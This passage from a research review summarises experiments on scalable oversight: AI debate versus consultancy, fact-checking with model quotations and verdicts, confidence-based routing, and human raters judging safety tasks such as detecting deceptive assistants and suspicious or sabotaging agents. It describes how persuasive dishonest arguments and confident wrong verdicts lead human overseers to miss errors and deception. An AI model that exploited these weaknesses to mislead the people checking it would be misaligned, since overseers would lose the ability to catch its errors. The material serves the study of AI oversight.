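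The title of the paper refers to a further result. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Khan and colleagues measured this with models as judges, not people. They ran a tournament and gave each debater two ratings, *E*ᶜ for arguing the correct answer and *E*ᴵ for arguing the incorrect one. If a model debates a copy of itself, the ratings predict that the correct side will win with probability:

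1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴵ − *E*ᶜ)/400))

If a model is equally persuasive on both sides, the judge is right 50% of the time, however skilled the model is. A 100-point lead for the correct side raises this to 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76%. Better debaters were more persuasive on both sides, but the correct side gained more, so the judge's accuracy rose. With consultants, selecting for persuasion helped the incorrect side more. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

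It isn't known whether human judges would show the same trend. The human evidence consists of two comparisons in Michael and colleagues' study, where judges did better with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4, and worse with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4. These comparisons fit the trend but can't establish it. The selection was also mild compared with training a model for a long time to win, and such training might turn up dishonest strategies nobody has seen yet.

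### Missing a text and missing a skill

The judges in these story experiments lacked information, but they could understand a genuine quotation from a science fiction story as soon as someone showed it to them. Someone who cannot program, by contrast, may not understand the decisive line of code even when a debater points to it.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts differed from their judges only in access to the story. They also say that the result depends on verified quotations. Without these, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story that supported its answer, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell. Model judges were less accurate when they saw arguments without quotations. They were more accurate with quotations alone than with both together, much as the human judges in 2022 had done best with excerpts alone. A good part of what judges gain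 from these debates may be well-chosen evidence, and the opponent may contribute mainly by making sure both sides' evidence comes out.

A group at New York University that included researchers from both story experiments tried to test a real gap in skill. They showed non-programmers a piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the code would produce. Either two models argued for opposite answers, or one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong in half the cases. Judges could also search the web, but they visited less than one site per session on average.

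The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates, ten consultancies and five judges who had already worked on Khan and colleagues' trials. The first used fairly easy problems with GPT-4-Turbo. The second used harder problems with Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers gave the models a step-by-step record of what the code did when it ran. Another copy of the model had altered the dishonest side's record to support the wrong output.

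The group then dropped the project. Judges were so accurate after consultancy that the experiment did not simulate the danger it was meant to test, a model able to exploit a person's ignorance. The models could not argue competently for the wrong output on easy problems, and both sides made too many mistakes on harder ones. The researchers blamed this on the models having been trained to be honest as well as helpful. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so they had to remove any such wording. They did not regard the outcome as evidence against debate, and suggested trying again with models trained only to be helpful.

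That explanation is reasonable, and 20 sessions per pilot would have settled little anyway. But it leaves open the more important question of how often refuting a lie takes longer than telling it, which stories can't show. This may happen when an honest debater has to teach the judge some programming before the judge can see the lie.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, used claims about COVID-19, on which people often have prior views, unlike an obscure science fiction story. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Judges said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o,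 and then answered again. They could ask questions during the rounds, and the models had reference sources to cite.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, where the consultant was again assigned to one side at random, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 for sceptical ones. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised that of sceptical judges by 5.

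When judges began with the right answer and a lone consultant argued against it, about half of them gave it up. Rahman and colleagues also assessed the judges' confidence using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which was worse than the baseline.

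In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no text that the judges couldn't see. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The five experiments with human judges involved 507 people recruited online. Each person saw only one topic, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

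Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant increase. After consultancy, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, though they became more confident.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The debate group happened to start well below chance, with 38 of its 92 people correct at first and 53 at the end. A rough 95% interval around the final score runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, and the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups are not clearly different. The evidence is somewhat stronger when these judges are combined with people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. The combined readers got 61.3% right after reading, which chance is unlikely to explain, and 74% of their verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct.

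Voting seemed to improve accuracy, although discussion did not. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into small groups and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Using weaker models as judges gave mixed results.

Even the best result here is far below the 88% that people reached on stories. The models had no quotations that judges could trust without checking, and the judges had opinions to overcome. The task was still hard mainly because the judges lacked knowledge, since the questions did not require long chains of reasoning. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, so the answer key may contain errors.

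### What to compare debate with

In every comparison with consultancy above, the researchers decided which answer the consultant would defend, and it was the wrong one about half the time. Michael and colleagues did this to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model that people can't check learns to be convincing rather than correct. An even split also stops the judge from scoring well just by agreeing with the consultant.

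*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer at deployment is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This is closer to open consultancy, which is much harder to beat if the model is usually right.

The formula for accuracy given earlier, *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*c*, shows by how much. In assigned consultancy, *p* is about 0.5 by design. Two of the studies report enough to work out *r* and *c*, if one assumes that Michael and colleagues' human consultants argued for each side equally often:

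| | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right when consultant right (*r*) | about 88% | 84% |
| Judge right when consultant wrong (*c*) | 60% | 37% |
| Consultancy as tested (*p* about 0.5) | 74% | 60% |
| Consultancy if *p* were 0.9 | 85% | 79% |
| Debate | 84% | 70% |

If judges behaved as they did in the two studies, they would be more accurate with consultancy than with debate once the consultant was right more than about 86% of the time in one study and 70% in the other. A judge who copied such a consultant's answers would do about as well or better. Debate is useful when the model's own answers are less reliable than that, or when nobody knows how reliable they are.

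The judges would probably behave differently, though. If they knew the consultant was usually right, they would trust it more, which would raise *r* and lower *c*. Its errors might also be harder to catch than the assigned ones, because a model arguing for its own wrong answer doesn't reveal the error as GPT-4 did when told to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

Training may also change *p*. If the verdicts let most wrong answers through, the model may learn to produce more of them, so a method that catches more errors could be better for training even if its overall accuracy is slightly lower. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used models as judges, describes assigned consultancy as probably a weak baseline for this comparison and also tested versions in which the model chose its side. The judge followed the model's choice less often when an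 opponent was present. This made the judge slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly, but also less likely to endorse a wrong choice.

Debate can also be compared with a baseline in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer, with no rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their chat participants a pair of arguments of this kind. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared this "double consultancy" with debate, again using a model as the judge. On easier questions, accuracy was 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with a consultant for each side and 82.5% with a debate. On harder ones, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides, even without rebuttals, therefore accounted for almost all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder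 ones.

None of the human experiments described here compared debate with a model defending its own best answer. None tested what rebuttals add for people who cannot read the source, who should benefit from them most if the argument for debate is right.

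## Fact-checking with model verdicts or with evidence alone

In some of the debate experiments, judges did at least as well with excerpts from the source alone as with excerpts plus the arguments built on them. Fact-checking experiments can test this more directly, because a model that checks a claim produces search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level, and researchers can show people some of these and hide the rest. The results favour showing the evidence and hiding the verdict, at least on claims the model is unsure about. But the benefit was small, and in one experiment it disappeared once people had practised.

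### Explanations against retrieved passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared a model's explanations with the passages behind them. They used 200 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people. Checking each claim took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers recruited 80 people online and divided them into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims, and the others saw one of the following:

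- ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had found;
- a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote from the same paragraphs;
- two "contrastive" explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false;
- the paragraphs together with the verdict and explanation.

People got 59% of claims right without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation took them about one minute per claim and the paragraphs two and a half, so the explanation looked like the better form of help. Sorting the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right gives a different picture:

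| Accuracy (%) | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Contrastive explanations | 73 | 56 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87 | 43 |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

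Even so, people would have scored higher by accepting every ChatGPT verdict, because 78% of the verdicts were right. They rejected 13% of the correct verdicts, which lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and corrected only 35% of the wrong ones, which raised it by about 8.

Those who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave the same places for his death and burial. Like cross-examination by chat, this check works only while the model is inconsistent.

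Contrastive explanations made people much less likely to accept a wrong verdict, but they also lowered accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. Since those were the large majority, the gain was not worth the loss. People mostly chose the side that sounded stronger, and ChatGPT could make the wrong side sound good by stating falsehoods. It supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by repeating that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. In other cases both explanations reached the same conclusion, which revealed the answer. A more capable model would probably not make that mistake.

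Reading both the explanation and the paragraphs took people 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than reading the paragraphs alone, and did not make them significantly more accurate. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it may mean that a wrong verdict affects how people read the evidence next to it.

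### Showing parts of a fact-checker's output

Jain and colleagues studied this more closely with a stronger fact-checker and more realistic material. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the answer key. The participants, hired through Prolific, had been screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and they could search the web.

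The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from human demonstrations to check a sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most useful quotations, which software checked against the search results word for word.
4. Explain whether the quotations support each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

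The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They used the most common verdict as the rating and the share of runs that gave it as the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs returned "accurate", the rating would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual participants and 80.6% for a majority vote among several of them. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote did better, with 71.3% correct compared with the AI's 60.5%.

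Jain and colleagues then tested whether an assistant that was worse than people on these 280 sentences could still help people check them. They formed ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts, much like a debate without rebuttals. The table shows individual accuracy on these sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the unassisted group.

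| What people saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% (higher) | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict alone | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
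| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% (higher) | about 45% (lower) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% (higher) | lower |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Adding the reasoning and verdict raised the retention rate from about 71% to 86% but cut the correction rate from about 61% to 45%. The quotations alone raised the retention rate by 8 points and left the correction rate roughly unchanged. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

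The harm from the fuller output is better established than the benefit from the quotations. The fall in accuracy on the AI's errors was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing nine groups with the same baseline. The quotations group was also not significantly more accurate than most other assisted groups. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy on the AI's errors, but neither fall was statistically significant.

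### Why a verdict can undo the value of evidence

People can adopt a model's verdict without checking anything, and its reasoning guides how they read the evidence. Suppose a sentence says that regulators approved a drug in 2015, but the quoted source says that the company applied for approval that year. Someone who sees only the quotation has to compare it with the sentence and may notice the difference. If they first read "the source confirms approval in 2015", they may not look closely at the quotation.

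This matters most where the AI is unsure. Its verdicts on the 280 sentences were only somewhat better than chance, but its searches could still have found the right pages. Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations work well on these sentences because they show what the search found without the AI's unreliable verdict. Their data do not prove this, because they sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, and a wrong verdict can follow from good evidence. A better test would also record whether the quotations supported the correct verdict.

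The time people took fits this account. Every form of help made them slower than unassisted raters, and search results and quotations slowed them more than most other forms, perhaps because people opened the links and read them. In Si and colleagues' study, participants who were given an explanation saved time largely by not reading the source.

In a further test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted people did better with this incentive on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than unassisted people.

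Evidence also has to be easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an earlier experiment in which people opened a model's linked sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own trial, 208 non-experts could open two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict and its certainty. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain. Participants in every condition most often named the evidence as the most useful information, although they used it less when they had an explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the evidence.

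*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance in that trial, and that people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The trial made a different comparison from Jain and colleagues' study, whose result seems to conflict with this one. The group without explanations still saw the AI's verdict and certainty, so the trial does not show how people would have done with the evidence alone. Participants also had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, rather than judge whether the claim was true. Warren and colleagues chose this question because people in early test sessions, when asked whether a claim was true, often read the evidence and ignored the AI.

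### Keeping the model's answer when it is confident

Quotations helped on the 280 sentences, but people with assistance were still less accurate than the AI over the full set. Jain and colleagues therefore combined assistance with routing, which uses the AI's rating when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to people.

An invented example with two confidence bands shows how this can beat both. An AI checks 1,000 claims, is confident about 800 of them and unsure about 200:

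| Claims judged correctly | Confident (800) | Unsure (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 760 (95%) | 110 (55%) | 870 |
| People alone | 640 (80%) | 140 (70%) | 780 |
| AI on confident claims, people on the rest | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| The same, with evidence for people | 760 | 156 (78%) | 916 |

People are much worse than the AI overall, but they add 30 correct answers because they judge only the claims on which they are better. The gain over the AI alone is:

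share of claims routed to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those claims)

Here the gain from routing is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.55), or 3 percentage points. This gain depends on the AI's confidence being informative. If the 200 claims were a random sample instead, the AI would get about 87% of them right and people 78%, so routing would lower total accuracy by 1.8 points.

In the real experiment, people decided the 280 low-confidence sentences, about 15% of the total. Majority votes by unassisted people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. In a later round, 264 people rated low-confidence sentences while seeing the search results and quotations. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, significantly above both the AI alone and routing to unassisted people. Combining people and AI thus achieved complementarity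 on a task where the AI alone was clearly better than people alone.

It is unclear how much of the last two points came from the quotations, because the later round was open to people who had taken part before, and they had been improving. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, now more practised, unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing to unassisted raters gave 90.3% and routing to raters with quotations gave 90.5%, no real difference. Showing raters the full output, with its verdict and confidence, now did harm even on average, lowering individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Comparisons between rounds are rough because the rounds collected different numbers of ratings per sentence, but practice could explain about half of the gain that first appeared to come from the quotations.

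Jain and colleagues conclude that the right form of help changes as raters improve. The later result is probably the better guide for an organisation that employs the same raters for months. Quotations may be most useful for new raters, and the organisation would have to keep measuring whether the quotations still help.

Routing also misses errors the AI makes with high confidence. The AI was wrong on roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was high enough for its rating to stand without human review. Those errors make up about three quarters of the errors left in the best result, so even perfect raters could have raised total accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they scored the method, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

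### Who should see the prediction

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked which claims a person should decide and what the person should know about the AI's opinion. They used about 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia, 65% of them true. GPT-4o, without internet access, gave each statement a probability of being true, and the researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants saw only the probability from the AI, with no reasoning or quotations. They also had a link to a Google search.

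In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The researchers used these judgments to estimate *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI gives probability *x*. Someone who follows the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The resulting rule is to let the AI decide whenever that probability exceeds *V*(*x*).

At *x* = 0.5, following the AI is no better than guessing, while people got 62% right, so they should decide. Once the AI's probability fell below 33% or rose above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. A second experiment with new participants tested the resulting policies:

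| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing the prediction | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the prediction | 74.9% |

Routing significantly beat the AI alone, as Jain and colleagues also found. Showing people the prediction on the cases they decided added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense because a person learns almost nothing from a probability near 50%. Quotations can still be informative when the verdict is not, but this experiment did not test them. If people have to make every decision for legal or political reasons, the prediction is worth showing because it raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A simpler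 version that gave only one of three probabilities did just as well.

Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI too little weight, whereas Jain and colleagues found over-reliance. Both can be true, because Jain and colleagues asked whether people did worse on cases the AI got wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues asked whether people would have done better overall by following it more. Si and colleagues' participants had both problems. The kind of help also differed, and a bare probability gives people no argument that could persuade them.

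People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they trusted their own information too much. In the first stage, statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting any undue distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. If that is right, showing evaluators how often they are wrong would help more than telling them how reliable the AI is. The estimate rests on a model of how people combine their own information with the AI's, and it may not extend to specialists. An earlier study of radiologists found that they also gave the AI too little weight but showed no sign of overconfidence.

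People also made less effort when the AI's verdict was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI marked as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. The effect on the quality of their own information was modest, but the drop in effort is another reason not to ask people to confirm confident verdicts.

### A stronger fact-checker

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later repeated the calculation on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. With web search, the model alone classified 86.4% of them correctly. If people made every decision after seeing its prediction, estimated accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best routing policy would send 13.9% of statements to people and raise accuracy to only 86.7%. With GPT-4o, the same policy would have sent 45.5% of statements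 to people and raised accuracy by more than two percentage points over the AI alone.

This comparison had no new participants, so it assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. It also does not cover people who see the newer model's quotations, which may be better than anything they would find themselves.

A gain of less than half a point is also smaller than the likely error in the answer key. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key, and judged the key wrong or ambiguous on 12. If the other disagreements are similar, the model's true error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and this answer key is no longer accurate enough to show whether people add anything.

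## Eight safety tasks rated with and without assistance

Fact-checking suits assisted evaluation because a quotation can often settle whether a claim is true. Someone deciding whether an AI agent is sabotaging its work, or whether a robot should refuse an order, may have no such evidence to look for. In July and August 2026, Shi and colleagues collected ratings on tasks of this kind. Assistance barely changed people's overall accuracy, but it made them much less likely to correct the model's errors.

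The study covers 3,957 items from eight datasets. The 416 raters, recruited through Prolific, gave 35,613 ratings. Each item received three ratings without help and three with each of two kinds of help. Except where individual raters are mentioned, the human answer below is the most common of the three ratings.

### How the tasks were chosen

Each task had to resemble real oversight work, such as auditing or monitoring, and reflect how people use AI now or soon will. To exclude benchmarks that models had nearly mastered, Shi and colleagues ran a screening model on 100 to 200 items from each promising benchmark and required a score below 70%. This excluded a test of finding backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%, and a test about models that exploit flaws in how they are scored, on which it scored 96%. The researchers rejected other benchmarks because a language model had produced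 the answer key and no person had checked it, or because they could not obtain the data.

| Dataset | What the rater decides | Items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which of four statements about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Attune | Which of two chatbot replies the user preferred | 800 |
| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse | 640 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive | 464 |
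| BBEH-Safety | Answers to reasoning puzzles, including who is lying | 300 |
| FACTS | The answer to a difficult factual question | 300 |
| Diff-Aware | Questions about bias, based on legislation and medical sources | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously during a long task | 106 |

The 70% limit restricts the results to tasks on which models do badly, so people had more errors to correct than they would on oversight tasks that models already do almost perfectly. People and models were also about equally accurate, unlike in sandwiching, where the model has more knowledge than the person.

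### Candidate answers and subtasks

Both kinds of help come from the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The questions covered specialised knowledge, long texts and deception. In the first method, people saw the model's two most likely answers. In the second, the model divided each question into smaller questions and answered each with a confidence score. People had to answer the smaller questions on which its confidence was below 80% and could override its answers to the rest. The model then combined these answers into a final one.

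When the model was wrong, people who saw its two candidate answers still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions.

The subtasks helped with questions that can be split into separate lookups. Accuracy on 20 factual questions rose from 45% to 55%. But with the subtasks, all 17 answers to the items about deceptive AI were wrong, although unassisted people had got nine right. In one item, a tutoring chatbot tried to make a user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

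Shi and colleagues adapted both methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers with reasons. Raters saw the answers in random order and without the model's confidence, to make them less inclined to pick the one the model was most confident in. Gemini 3 Flash answered each subtask several times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. When confidence was high, Gemini filled in the answer and raters could edit it. Raters had to answer the other subtasks themselves. Gemini also had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question, to prevent failures like the gardening one.

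### Similar totals, fewer corrections

Over all 3,957 items, people were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. Sorting the items by whether the assisting model answered correctly on its own shows two much larger changes, which mostly cancel out:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
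| Candidate answers, where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Subtasks, where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Subtasks, where Gemini was right | about 78% | about 89% |

With candidate answers, people got roughly 190 more items right where Sonnet was right but 220 fewer where it was wrong, so overall accuracy fell slightly. With subtasks, they got about 290 more right where Sonnet was right and about 210 fewer where it was wrong, so overall accuracy rose slightly. The correction rate dropped by 14 to 16 points with both methods.

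Overall accuracy can mislead an overseer, as in the household robot task. Unassisted people correctly rejected unsafe detailed plans 89.7% of the time, but this fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. People became more accurate on safe plans, so overall accuracy changed by about two points or less. If letting a robot do something dangerous is worse than stopping it unnecessarily, both kinds of help made the raters worse at this task.

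The effects also varied widely between tasks. The next table covers the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for testing. They used the other 794 to fit their routing rules.

| Accuracy on test items (%) | No help | Candidates | Subtasks | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 71.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| Attune | 46.1 | 50.2 | 44.7 | 53.4 | 48.8 |
| SafeAgent | 84.7 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.6 |
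| Liar's Bench | 46.9 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 42.6 |
| BBEH-Safety | 39.9 | 41.6 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| FACTS | 80.4 | 53.3 | 76.7 | 81.2 | 89.2 |
| Diff-Aware | 37.9 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 84.5 | 72.4 |
| SHADE-Arena | about 61 | 66.0 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

Both methods raised accuracy on the bias questions by more than 30 points. The models were far better than unassisted people at these questions, and assisted people did no better than the model that helped them. The subtasks had ruined the detection of suspicious agents in the earlier experiment, but they did not do so here. Accuracy on SHADE-Arena rose by about 10 points, matching what Gemini achieved alone.

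Accuracy fell most on the factual questions, where candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points over the full set. Sonnet wrote these candidates without web search, although it could search when the researchers measured its own accuracy. An assistant with search would probably have lowered raters' accuracy much less. People without help got about 80% of these questions right, so the plausible candidates seem to have led many raters away from answers they could have found themselves.

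### Why raters missed the right answer

Showing people several candidates rarely helped them notice when the model's first choice was wrong, although that was its purpose. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right. Among raters who chose one of the candidates, only 11% picked the right one on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune.

Both tasks have two possible answers, so random picking would have given 50%. But the items were also hard for unassisted people, who were right only about 28% of the time on Liar's Bench and 36% on Attune on the test items Sonnet got wrong. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, since one describes individual choices and the other majority answers, but they suggest that the candidates lowered accuracy that was already below chance.

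Xu and colleagues suspected that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second. That can't be the whole explanation, because the raters in the later study saw the candidates in random order. Sonnet's written reasons may still have revealed its preference. In one Liar's Bench conversation, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The answer key labels this deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet was 95% confident that it was not deceptive. It described the assistant's statement as truthful and introduced the other view with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who read this chose "not deceptive".

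The subtasks failed differently, because they often left people little to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left no blanks for the rater in 86.5% of sessions. Raters mostly reviewed the model's work, although the method was supposed to direct their effort to the parts where the model needed help.

Dividing a task into subtasks can also push people towards an answer. In one Attune item, a user worried that streaming had changed how artists write. The user preferred the reply that engaged with this point, and so did all three unassisted raters. Gemini's subtasks included judging which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall. Gemini had already answered both in favour of the other reply, which all three assisted raters chose. Each subtask restated Gemini's preference, although the raters appeared to be working through separate considerations.

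People assisted by a model can do worse than the model alone. One factual question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini, answering alone, correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn, but the three raters saw only its answers to the subtasks. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had supplied, and each named a different wrong director.

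### The opportunity and the ideal selector

If assistance makes people repeat the model's errors, an alternative is to collect their judgements without help and choose between the two answers afterwards. Shi and colleagues measure how much this could achieve with two quantities:

- The opportunity, *Ω*, is the share of items on which the person is right and the model is wrong.
- The risk, *R*, is the share on which the person is wrong and the model is right.

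An ideal selector would always choose the right answer when either side had it. Its accuracy would be the model's accuracy plus *Ω*. Its lead over the better side would be the smaller of *Ω* and *R*, since the better side already gets more of the disputed items right.

Unassisted people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would raise accuracy by 12.7 points to 78.0%. In the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, where the model was much more accurate than the people, the possible gain over the model alone was only 8.9 points.

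Assistance lowers this ceiling. With candidate answers, the lower correction rate reduces the opportunity to about 7.1% and the ideal selector's accuracy to about 72.4%. With subtasks, the ceiling for people paired with Gemini falls from 76.6% to about 71.4%, even though the people became more accurate. An organisation combining human and model answers could therefore get less accurate combined answers by giving its raters help that improves their own scores.

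People also complemented each model better than the other model did. On the test items, choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would score 74.9%, while choosing perfectly between people's answers and either model's would score 78.1% to 79.1%. The two models tended to fail on the same items. Unassisted people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate overall.

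The ideal selector's score includes lucky guesses, however. About half of the items have only two possible answers, and on those a coin flip would be right half the time when the model was wrong. For a model that is right on 65.3% of such items, the opportunity from a coin would be about 17%, which is more than the opportunity from people here. No real selector could use it, because it couldn't tell when the coin was right. Even an excellent selector would therefore probably fall well short of the 78.0% limit.

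Some of the corrections follow patterns that are hard to explain by chance. In the part of Liar's Bench where trading agents receive inside tips and then report to a manager, people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and they made the opposite mistake on only two. In one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

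Other corrections may have more to do with the format of the questions. On CulturalBench, almost every item has exactly one true statement. Sonnet won the disagreements by 133 to 20 when it marked exactly one statement as true, but people won by 96 to 23 when it marked several. Requiring the model to choose a single statement might correct many of these errors without any human rater.

### Why routing captured so little

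A real selector has to choose without knowing which answer is right. Shi and colleagues tried the kind of confidence-based routing that had worked for fact-checking. They measured the model's confidence in four ways, including asking for it directly and checking how often five answers to the same question agreed. They then used one of three rules:

- Choose whichever side is more confident.
- Choose the person when the model's confidence is below a threshold.
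- Estimate from both sides' confidence how likely each is to be right, and choose the likelier one.

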